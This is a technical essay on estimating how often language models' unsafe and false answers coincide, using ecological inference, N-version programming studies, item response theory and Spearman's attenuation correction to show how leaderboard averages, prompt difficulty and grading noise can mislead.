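King gives the example of a Pennsylvania precinct in 1990 that was 88% Hispanic and had a turnout of 19%. Hispanic turnout must have been between roughly 7% and 21%, but turnout among everyone else could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

Leo Goodman proposed a method in the same year that gives a single estimate instead of a range. In its simplest form, it assumes that $c$ and $d$ are the same in every group. A weaker version lets them vary from group to group, provided they do not vary systematically with $a$. For a leaderboard, this would mean that models with more unsafe answers are no more and no less likely than other models to be wrong when their answer is safe, and likewise when it is unsafe. The points $(a_m, b_m)$ should then scatter around a straight line:

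$$b = d + (c - d)\,a$$

Goodman's regression fits this line to the averages. Its height at $a = 0$ estimates $d$, and its height at $a = 1$ estimates $c$.

King reports that Goodman clearly warned against using the method when its assumptions do not hold, but that researchers often used it anyway. Expert witnesses began relying on it in Voting Rights Act lawsuits after the US Supreme Court endorsed it in *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986).

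In Firebaugh's example of the 1968 election, the assumption fails because white voters' support for George Wallace was higher where more Black people lived, so $d$ rose with $a$. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots Wallace's vote in each county against the Black share of its population. In South Carolina, he did worse in counties with more Black residents, but in North Carolina he did better. A line through the North Carolina points would suggest that Black voters favored him more than white voters did. But in a survey covering the former Confederacy, 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they had chosen him.

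### Goodman's regression on the five models

In the disjoint five-model example, the points are (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and so on up to (0.5, 0.5), and the fitted line is $b = a$. The line's height is 0 at $a = 0$ and 1 at $a = 1$, so Goodman's regression implies that every unsafe answer is false and every safe answer is true. The estimated joint failure rate therefore averages 30% over the five models, but the actual rate is zero for every model because no failure is shared.

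The error comes from $d$, the share of safe answers that are false. It is 11% for model A, 25% for B, 43% for C, 67% for D and 100% for E. The models with more unsafe answers also have a higher $d$, which Goodman's assumption rules out. The regression attributes the resulting rise in $b$ to the unsafe answers.

Checking the fit does not help, because the line passes exactly through all five points. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out that if the conditional rates were constant, the line would fit perfectly, with an $R^2$ of exactly 1. But as this example shows, a perfect fit does not establish that the rates are constant.

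No other test of the averages could reveal the error either. Five other models could have the same failure rates, but with every model's unsafe answers also being its false ones. Their leaderboard would be identical, and Goodman's regression would be correct for them. Any method that uses only the averages must give the same answer for both sets of models, so it must be wrong about at least one set.

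In the nested arrangement, the points run from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.1), and the line is $b = 0.6 - a$. At $a = 1$, $b$ is −0.4, which would mean that −40% of unsafe answers are false. That is impossible, so something is wrong, but an estimate between 0 and 1 would not show that the assumption holds.

### The neighborhood model

Goodman's regression produced such an impossible estimate in a lawsuit over the electoral districts of Los Angeles County, which went to trial in 1989. The plaintiffs used the regression to argue that Hispanic and other voters supported different candidates. *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1990) criticizes that analysis. The statistician David Freedman and his four co-authors had consulted for the law firm defending the county. In one contest, the regression put a candidate's support among Hispanic voters at 231%.

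Freedman and his co-authors also showed that the assumption was implausible. The share of Hispanic registered voters who were Democrats rose from 54% in the least Hispanic precincts to about 90% in the most Hispanic ones. To show how much depended on the assumption, they proposed an alternative, the *neighborhood model*, which assumes that Hispanic and other voters within a precinct behave alike.

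One version of this model fits the same line to the same data as Goodman's regression but interprets it differently. In the 1982 primary for sheriff, the line predicted that Feliciano, a Hispanic candidate, would receive votes from 7.4% of registered voters in a precinct with no Hispanic voters and 18.4% in one with only Hispanic voters. In a precinct with 50 Hispanic registered voters and 450 others, Goodman's regression applies the 18.4% to the 50 and the 7.4% to the 450, which gives 9.2 votes from Hispanic voters and 33.3 from the others. The neighborhood model applies the line's prediction for that precinct, 8.5%, to everyone, which gives 4.25 and 38.25. Both methods predict a total of 42.5 votes, so comparing their predictions with the actual total of 40 cannot show which split is better.

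For a leaderboard, the neighborhood model would assume that within each model, safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to be false. This is simply the independence baseline. Applied to the disjoint five-model example, the two methods give very different results from the same averages. The percentages below pool the responses of all five models:

| | Unsafe answers that are false | Safe answers that are false | Joint failure rate |
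|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's regression | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Neighborhood model | 37% | 27% | 11% |
| True values | 0% | 43% | 0% |

The neighborhood model is more accurate here, but it would be less accurate than Goodman's regression if the failures were identical. Freedman and colleagues compared the two methods on party registration in Los Angeles, where the true figures were available. Among Hispanic registered voters, 66.8% were Democrats, against 53.5% of other registered voters. Goodman's regression estimated 80.5% and 50.1%, more than doubling the gap. The neighborhood model estimated 61.0% and 54.5%, which understated the gap but was closer overall.

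King objects that the neighborhood model assumes away the racial differences it is supposed to measure, even though decades of surveys have found them. He adds that even if the assumption held for one set of precincts, redrawing their boundaries would generally break it. These are good reasons not to treat the model's estimates as true, but its success in Los Angeles still shows that a reasonable-looking line can mislead.

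### King's method and the dispute over it

King's own method combines Goodman's approach with Duncan and Davis's bounds. For each group, the two totals tie $c_m$ and $d_m$ together, because a higher value of one requires a lower value of the other:

$$d_m = \frac{b_m - a_m c_m}{1 - a_m}$$

On a square graph with $c$ on the horizontal axis and $d$ on the vertical axis, this equation is a straight line, and the group's true pair of values lies somewhere on the part of it inside the square. King's basic model assumes that the pairs for all the groups come from a single bell-shaped distribution that is cut off at the edges of the square and does not depend on $a$. The method estimates the center and shape of this distribution from all the lines together. It then estimates each group's values from the part of the distribution along that group's line, so every estimate is a possible value.

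In the disjoint five-model example, all five lines meet at one corner of the square, where $c = 1$ and $d = 0$. A single cluster of values fits best there, and Goodman's answer is the same point. The true values are at the opposite end of each line, where $c = 0$. Keeping the estimates within their bounds does not correct this error, because the wrong answer is within the bounds for every model.

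King constructed a similar example to show how the method could fail. He kept all the totals in an artificial dataset the same but moved the true values toward the edges of the square. The region calculated to contain 95% of the true values then contained none. The estimates of the overall averages were still accurate, because King had avoided creating a relation between the true values and $a$. He thought the example was so artificial that it would probably never arise in practice, and he reported accurate results on several real datasets with known answers, including voter registration by race in the South in the 1960s.

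Freedman and three colleagues published a critical review of the book in 1998. In their test data, King's method did no better than Goodman's regression, and the neighborhood model was the most accurate. King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), accusing the reviewers of misunderstanding his approach and their own results, and complaining that they had refused to share their data and software. The reviewers answered in *Rejoinder to King* (online edition, 2012) that his method works on some datasets and fails on others, and that his diagnostic checks do not distinguish the two. Their more basic objection was that totals are generally not enough to determine how subgroups behave.

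Wendy K. Tam Cho reached a similar conclusion about the basic model in *If the Assumption Fits*. According to Cho, the model's assumptions often do not suit aggregate data, and an extended version can correct some of the problems but is usually hard to apply properly.

The reviewers' basic objection is correct, and King also accepts in his book that no method can be accurate in every case. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's basic model, like Goodman's regression, must assume that the conditional rates are unrelated to the makeup of the group. King's use of the bounds often makes the estimates more precise when that assumption holds, but does not remove the bias when it fails. How often it holds well enough has to be tested with data, and the answer for precincts need not apply to language models.

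### Tests on real ballots

Ballots from the 2020 US election are much like responses graded on two dimensions, because each ballot records a vote for president and a vote for the House of Representatives. Kuriwaki and McCartan used anonymous records of individual ballots from 63 congressional districts to find how many voters split their ticket between parties. They then tried to estimate those figures from precinct totals alone.

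In the part of Wisconsin's 8th district studied, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican candidate for the House. The line fitted to the precinct totals gave an estimate of 9%, and implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose that candidate. Across the districts, the methods tested, including King's, tended to underestimate ticket splitting, which made presidential and House votes look more closely linked than they were.

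The error goes in this direction because Biden's voters were least likely to split their ticket in precincts where almost everyone voted for Biden, Trump's voters were least likely to do so where almost everyone voted for Trump, and these one-sided precincts have the most influence on the slope of the line.

A similar error could easily occur with language models. If weaker models give more unsafe answers and also make more mistakes in both their safe and unsafe answers, then $c$ and $d$ both rise with $a$. The fitted line will then be too steep and will exaggerate how much more often unsafe answers are false than safe ones. Estimating $c$ is also harder if no model on the leaderboard fails very often on safety. When every safety failure rate is below 30%, for example, estimating $c$ means extending the line to 100%, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate.

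One remedy is to control for whatever makes the groups differ, so that the assumption needs to hold only among similar groups. For a leaderboard, the controls might be each model's size and developer. Kuriwaki and McCartan tried this with party registration in North Carolina, where Black voters were 54 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. King's method estimated the gap at 72 points. A newer method with controls for education, age, income and location reduced the error by 6 points, but its estimate was still too high. Controls also remove some of the variation between groups that the regression needs, and a few dozen models may not have enough left.

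Another option is to weaken the assumption and accept a range instead of a single estimate. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* allows the conditional rates to change linearly with the makeup of the group, and tests the resulting bounds on 8,430 datasets with known answers. If $c$ and $d$ each changed linearly with $a$ in the disjoint five-model example, the averages would allow a mean joint failure rate of 9 to 30%. This range is narrower than the Fréchet bounds of 0 to 30%, but it excludes the true value of zero because $d$ changes nonlinearly with $a$ in that example.

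## Why two failures fall on the same prompt or avoid each other

Some prompts are much more likely than others to draw an unsafe answer, and some are much more likely to draw a false one. If these are mostly the same prompts, the two failures will coincide more often than the independence baseline predicts, even if neither affects the other.

### Prompts that are hard in two ways

As before, let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be one model's chances of giving an unsafe answer and a false answer to prompt $i$. Suppose the two failures are independent given the prompt. This means that once we know which prompt the model is answering, learning that the response is unsafe tells us nothing more about whether it is false. The chance of both failures is then $p_i q_i$, and the joint failure rate is the average of these products over the $n$ prompts:

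$$j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i q_i = ab + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - a)(q_i - b) = ab + \operatorname{Cov}(p, q)$$

Multiplying out the brackets in the middle step turns the sum into the average of $p_i q_i$ minus $ab$, so adding $ab$ gives the average of $p_i q_i$. The joint failure rate is therefore the independence baseline plus the covariance of the two failure probabilities across prompts, so two failures can be independent on every prompt and still be related over the whole benchmark.

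Suppose that on half the prompts a model gives an unsafe answer 2% of the time, and on the other half 38% of the time. Suppose its chances of a false answer are also 2% on one half of the prompts and 38% on the other. Both failure rates average 20%, but the joint rate depends on how the two halves line up:

| Prompts that are hard on safety | Joint failure rate | Independence baseline | Phi | Unsafe answers that are false | Safe answers that are false |
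|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also hard on truthfulness | 7.2% | 4% | 0.20 | 36% | 16% |
| Half hard, half easy on truthfulness | 4% | 4% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Easy on truthfulness | 0.8% | 4% | −0.20 | 4% | 24% |

In the top row, 95% of the unsafe answers come from the hard prompts, where any answer has a 38% chance of being false. An unsafe answer is more likely to be false only because it probably came from a hard prompt.

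The covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in magnitude. Here both are 0.18, so the joint rate can differ from the baseline of 0.04 by at most 0.0324, and the top and bottom rows show these extremes. If every prompt had the same 20% chance of drawing an unsafe answer, the covariance would be zero no matter how much the chance of a false answer varied. Without some dependence within single prompts, a large overlap requires difficulty to vary a lot on both dimensions.

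### Programs from separate teams

Researchers in software reliability worked out this mathematics in the 1980s while studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the programs on every input and uses the output that the majority produce. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

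Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is usually too optimistic. They imagined a population of programmers and let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion whose programs fail on input $x$. If we pick two programs from this population separately and at random, the chance that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. For a randomly chosen input, the chance is

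$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under varying conditions. If each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

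Low failure rates do not make failures independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the other four are rare but hard. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail 0.003% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

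The same thing happens when a benchmark contains many easy prompts. In the bottom row of the table, the prompts that are hard on safety are easy on truthfulness, and the joint failure rate is 0.76%, about a fifth of the baseline. If that row describes 100 prompts and we add 900 on which the model never fails, the safety and truthfulness failure rates both fall to 2%, the baseline falls to 0.04%, and the joint rate falls to 0.076%, almost twice the baseline. Phi changes from negative to positive, even though the model behaves exactly as before on the original 100 prompts.

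Eckhardt and Lee's formula has a variance in it because both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a program written by method A and one written by method B both fail is

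$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

This is the same identity as for one model on two dimensions, with methods A and B replacing safety and truthfulness. A covariance can be negative, so two programs could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood and Miller computed a negative correlation from one experiment in which researchers had deliberately planted errors, although Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

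Two dimensions are more like two methods than like two programs from one population, because the prompts that elicit unsafe responses need not be the ones that require knowledge the model lacks. But two programs chosen separately are independent given the input, because choosing one does not affect the choice of the other. When a grader looks for two faults in a single response, independence given the prompt is an assumption that may be false.

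### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of N-version programming is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values differed.

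Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the calculation, there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above that.

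The clearest case is a pair of programs from different universities. One failed on 323 inputs, and the other failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on an average of 0.3 inputs.

Many other pairs shared no failures, but this does not show that their failures avoided each other. In 90 pairs made up of one program from each university, both programs failed at least once. In 54 of these pairs, the two programs never failed on the same input, but the expected number of shared failures under independence was also below one for each of the 54. When failures are this rare, even a million tests cannot distinguish avoidance from chance.

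Knight and Leveson also found that four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but those failures coincided on only eight inputs. Other programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Programs with the same mistake can therefore have failures that barely overlap, or one program's failures can contain the other's, depending on the rest of the code.

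Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics blamed casual programming, inadequate testing and the small size of the task, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance testing included only one identical pair.

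Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail on the same input. Some of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. They found no test of independence in the critics' published results. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics had taken part. Its results led to the rejection of independence as well.

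This convincingly defends their conclusion, which was only that the independence assumption failed for this particular program. It does not show how much failures would overlap in professional software, or that voting is useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that in the same experiment, groups of three programs that voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the study with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests shared failures on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, the kind of shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee had modeled. Majority voting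 still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three.

An excess over the baseline is hard to interpret if some tests are harder than others. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming problems and found that programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts. Their baseline assumes that all tests are equally likely to produce a failure. To reduce the effect of unequal difficulty, they analyzed ordinary tests and edge cases separately. This removes the covariance due to the difference between the two groups, but difficulty can still vary within each group.

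### Local independence in test theory

Psychologists and educational researchers face the same problem when they analyze exams. *Item response theory* models the chance that a particular person answers a particular question, or item, correctly. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each person has an ability $\theta$ and each item has a difficulty $d$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(d - \theta)}$$

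Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit more able has a 73% chance.

The theory usually assumes *local independence*, which means that for a person of known ability, getting one item right does not change the chance of getting another right. Answers are still correlated across people of different abilities. Suppose half of a class has a 90% chance on each of two items and the other half has a 30% chance. Each item has a 60% success rate overall, so if the answers were independent across the whole class, 36% of students would get both right. The actual figure is 45%, because a student who gets one item right is probably one of the stronger students.

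In an AI evaluation with two dimensions, each model needs two abilities and each prompt two difficulties. Let the superscripts $S$ and $T$ stand for safety and truthfulness. The chances that model $m$ fails on prompt $i$ are then

$$p_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\theta_m^S - d_i^S)}, \qquad q_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\theta_m^T - d_i^T)}$$

Local independence now means that the chance of both failures in one response is $p_{mi} q_{mi}$. Phi for a single model then depends on whether prompts that are hard on safety also tend to be hard on truthfulness. The correlation across models depends on whether models that are good at safety also tend to be good at truthfulness. These two relations are separate, so one can be positive while the other is negative.

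Local independence can fail even on an ordinary exam. If several questions are about the same reading passage, a student who misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, including ones that students of that ability usually get right. Two grades for a single response are even more likely to be related in this way, because both depend on the same words.

### Dependence within a single response

If the failures are not independent given the prompt, the identity also needs the average covariance across responses to the same prompt. With $s_i$ again standing for the chance that one response has both faults, it becomes

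$$j = ab + \operatorname{Cov}(p, q) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - p_i q_i)$$

*Exclusion* occurs when a response cannot have both faults. If testers check for needless refusals and harmful detail, a response that only refuses cannot also give harmful detail, so $s_i$ is zero for every prompt. This holds even when the same prompts tend to produce both faults, such as a borderline chemistry question that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers in too much detail. Exclusion can also be partial. A short refusal makes few factual claims, so it has fewer chances to be false than a long unsafe answer.

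*Entailment* occurs when one failure guarantees the other. If the rules for grading medical answers count every wrong dose as unsafe, an answer with a wrong dose fails on both truthfulness and safety. A program that does not run may fail on both function and security, depending on how the testers score it. Entailment puts the joint rate at its upper Fréchet bound, but the overlap may reflect how the failures are defined more than how the model behaves.

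A *common cause* is an event that makes both failures more likely without guaranteeing either. Suppose a model misreads a question in 20% of its responses. When it does, the response has a 90% chance of being unsafe and, independently, a 90% chance of being false. When it reads the question correctly, each chance is 5%. Each failure then occurs in 22% of responses. If the two failures were independent across all responses, both would occur in about 5% of them, but both occur in 16%. The arithmetic is the same as for easy and hard prompts, except that the difficulty varies between responses to one prompt. A grader who scores both dimensions can create a similar dependence by letting one visible flaw influence both grades.

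In the example with easy and hard prompts, the joint rate depends both on which prompts are hard and on what happens within each response:

| Prompts that are hard on safety | Never in the same response | Independent given the prompt | In the same response as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also hard on truthfulness | 0% | 7.2% | 20% |
| Easy on truthfulness | 0% | 0.8% | 2% |

Both failure rates are 20% in all six cases. If the prompts that are hard on safety are easy on truthfulness, even the strongest dependence within responses cannot raise the joint rate above 2%, because one of the two failures is rare on every prompt. If the same prompts are hard in both ways, the joint rate can be anything from 0 to 20%. Testers can distinguish these cases only by comparing $s_i$ with $p_i q_i$, which requires many responses to each prompt.

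If a model always gives the same response to a prompt, the covariance between two failures across prompts includes all of the dependence between them, including any that comes from exclusion, entailment or a common cause. A positive covariance therefore does not prove that the failures occur together because some prompts are harder than others.

### Two models on the same question

The identity also applies when two models answer the same question and are graded on one dimension, instead of one model being graded on two. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one model is wrong on question $i$ and $q_i$ the chance that the other is wrong. If the models answer separately, their errors are independent given the question, because neither model's random choice of words affects the other's. Any relation between their errors must then come from the questions or the grading.

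Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both kinds of dependence in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), using *Fermi questions*, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models and measured each error in powers of ten. To test for independence given the question, they took pairs of answers from copies of the same model and subtracted the model's average error on that question in that run. The correlations between the remaining errors were between −0.01 and 0.03. Across questions, however, the errors of two answers correlated at 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models.

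As a result, averaging the answers from a team of 30 copies reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. These errors are amounts rather than yes-or-no failures, so their correlations are not phi coefficients, but here too, errors that are independent given the question can still be strongly correlated across questions.

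In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems, scored each answer as right or wrong, and found correlations between models of about 0.40 to 0.65. If two models each fail on half of the problems and their failures correlate at 0.5, both fail on 37.5% of the problems, compared with 25% if their failures were independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured a different kind of overlap, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed in 60% of these cases on average, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, they agreed in 42% of these cases, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate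 models agreed more on their errors.

This does not show how often both models fail. Two models might rarely be wrong on the same question but always choose the same wrong answer when they are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two quantities. They calculate the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of those in which at least one is wrong. This equals the share in which both are wrong, multiplied by how often they agree when both are wrong. If two models fail independently at rates $a$ and $b$, both are wrong in a share $ab/(a + b - ab)$ of these cases, which is 11% if both rates are 20%. With the easy and hard questions of the earlier example, the share would be 22% if the same questions were hard for both models.

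The same questions are often hard for two models because both need the same knowledge or skill to answer them. Safety and truthfulness, however, can depend on different features of a prompt. A question about an obscure battle may be hard for every model to answer truthfully but unlikely to draw a dangerous answer from any of them. Even a high correlation between two models' factual errors is therefore not evidence that either model's unsafe answers tend to be false.

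## How noise, graders and sample size distort the comparison

In the earlier example where the same prompts were hard on both safety and truthfulness, the two failure probabilities (2% on easy prompts, 38% on hard ones) correlated perfectly, but phi was only 0.20. Phi was low because a single pass or fail is a very noisy measurement of a probability, and most responses pass even on the hard prompts.

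### Why averages correlate more strongly

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two ways in which chance affects a score. *Prediction noise* arises because a model can answer the same question differently next time, and *data noise* because the testers could have chosen other questions. Prediction noise weakens correlations between single outcomes. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave the formula for this effect, called *attenuation*, in 1904:

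$$r_{\text{obs}} = r^{*}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Here $r^{*}$ is the correlation between the underlying quantities, and $r_{\text{obs}}$ is the correlation between their noisy measurements. The *reliabilities* $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the share of each measurement's variance that comes from real differences instead of noise.

In the example, both failure rates are 20%, so a single pass or fail has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The underlying probabilities have a variance of only 0.18², or 0.0324. Both reliabilities are therefore 0.20, and a perfect correlation shrinks to 0.20. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces the noise:

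| Responses averaged per prompt | Reliability | Observed correlation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A leaderboard score averages many more responses. Suppose that models' failure rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and that each score comes from 1,000 prompts with as much prediction noise as in the example. Each score then has a reliability of about 0.95. If the underlying correlation is 0.5 both across prompts and across models, noise will reduce the observed correlation to about 0.10 across prompts, with one response each, and to about 0.48 across models. With 200 prompts, phi typically varies by about 0.07 by chance, so testers who found 0.10 might well conclude that the failures were unrelated.

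Human ratings can be noisy too. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimates that human ratings averaged by occupation had a reliability of 0.093. Under the usual assumptions, even a perfect measure could correlate with them at no more than about 0.30, the square root of the reliability. Averaging by family of occupations instead raised the estimated reliability to 0.731 and the limit to 0.85.

### Multiplying outcomes from different responses

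Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$ should recover $r^{*}$ if the errors in the two measurements are independent, as *Measured or Real?* (2026) explains. But two scores from one training run share that run's noise, which inflates their correlation. Two grades of one response can also share noise, for example when the model misreads the question.

Testers can avoid this by collecting at least two responses to each prompt and comparing the safety of one with the truthfulness of another. Suppose that $K$ responses to prompt $i$ include $u$ unsafe ones and $f$ false ones, and that $c$ are both. Then

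$$p_i q_i \approx \frac{uf - c}{K(K-1)}, \qquad p_i^2 \approx \frac{u(u-1)}{K(K-1)}, \qquad s_i \approx \frac{c}{K}$$

The product $uf$ counts every pairing of an unsafe response with a false one, and subtracting $c$ removes the pairings of a response with itself. If two of five responses are unsafe, three are false and one is both, the estimate of $p_i q_i$ is 5/20, or 0.25, while the estimate of $s_i$ is 0.20. The estimate of $p_i^2$ is 0.10. Squaring 2/5 instead would give 0.16, which is too high on average because it includes the noise.

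These estimates are crude for a single prompt, but their errors largely cancel over many prompts. The average of $p_i q_i$ minus $ab$ estimates the covariance of the two failure probabilities, and the average of $p_i^2$ minus $a^2$ estimates the variance of one of them. In the example, the covariance and both variances are all 0.0324, so the estimated correlation is 1, the correct value. The average of $s_i - p_i q_i$ separately measures any dependence within single responses.

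No correction works well when failure probabilities barely vary between prompts, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero. For 70 of the 100 image classes in one test in *Measured or Real?*, the corrected correlation between two scores for training images exceeded 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies Spearman's correction to human questionnaire data, caps such values at 1 and warns that underestimated reliabilities inflate the result.

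### Stable averages and changing answers

How much noise distorts the comparison depends on how often models change their answers. Larsen compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the label obtained from repeated sampling. A single response matched that label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when testers combine several temperatures. In all four models tested, labels were less stable on the prompts that the model complied with more often, so the noise is greatest among the prompts that produce most of the failures.

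Broadwater collected 100 responses per prompt at each temperature and found that one model's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In a second test, with about 225 prompts, four models looked similar when each gave three or fewer responses per prompt, but more sampling revealed substantial differences. Extra responses leave the expected failure rate unchanged but make the estimate more precise, especially for single prompts, where three responses cannot distinguish a 5% chance of failure from a 20% chance.

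An average can stay almost constant while the answers behind it change. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) varied the format of multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options, and tested 16 open models, many of them several years old. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX-20B stayed close to 29%, but its answer changed at least once on 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its accuracy was about 20% and its answer changed on only 23% of the questions. Errors on TruthfulQA thus tended to persist, while many on Med-HALT were close to random. Some changes were from one wrong answer to another, but a single Med-HALT run is still a poor guide to which questions the model will fail next time.

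*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested the safety of models' answers to clinical questions, many of which lacked important information. The models received either a standard prompt or one that told them to list the missing evidence and avoid unsupported diagnoses. Afrasyab repeated part of the test five times with two models. The safety label was the same all five times in only 68% of cases, yet the second prompt reduced unsafe answers by at least 25 percentage points in every repetition.

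### The ceiling on phi

Unequal failure rates lower the highest value that phi can reach, even without noise. If $a$ is the smaller rate, putting the upper Fréchet bound $j = a$ into the formula for phi gives

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}}$$

With rates of 5% and 50%, phi can be at most $\sqrt{0.025/0.475}$, or about 0.23. The Claude Sonnet programs had a phi of 0.88, which was already the maximum possible for their rates.

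Phi can therefore be small even when the relation is strong. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, 50% are false and 4.5% are both. Phi is only 0.18, but 90% of the unsafe answers are false, compared with 48% of the safe ones. Reports of phi should also include the two failure rates, the joint rate, the joint rate expected under independence (here 2.5%) and the conditional rates. Dividing phi by its ceiling gives 0.80 here, and this ratio is easier to compare between models with different failure rates.

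The *odds ratio* is also useful to report. The odds that an unsafe answer is false are 9 to 1, and the odds for a safe answer are about 0.92 to 1, so the ratio is 9.8. Unequal rates do not limit how large the odds ratio can be, but it is zero or infinite when one cell of the two-by-two table is empty, and a few responses can change it a lot when a cell is nearly empty.

Across models, two sets of averages can still correlate perfectly when every model is unsafe at most 5% of the time and untruthful about half the time.

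### Ranking systems and judging single outputs

Researchers who evaluate translation and summarization faced these problems long before language models were used as graders. Metrics such as BLEU matched human judgments much better for whole systems than for single segments.

Attenuation alone could produce such a gap. For example, if human scores for one system's translations have a standard deviation of 1, and a metric reproduces each score with a random error whose standard deviation is 2, the metric correlates with the human scores at 0.45 across single segments. After averaging 1,000 segments per system, the correlation across systems is 0.95 if the systems' average human scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the systems are closer in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.62, even though the metric's error on each segment is unchanged.

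A high correlation across a varied group of systems is weak evidence that a metric can separate the best ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes this objection to tests of language models as graders of search results. Scores can vary much less among the best systems than across a varied group. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) restricts its analysis to ten frontier models, differences between the models account for only 1.9 to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four question sets.

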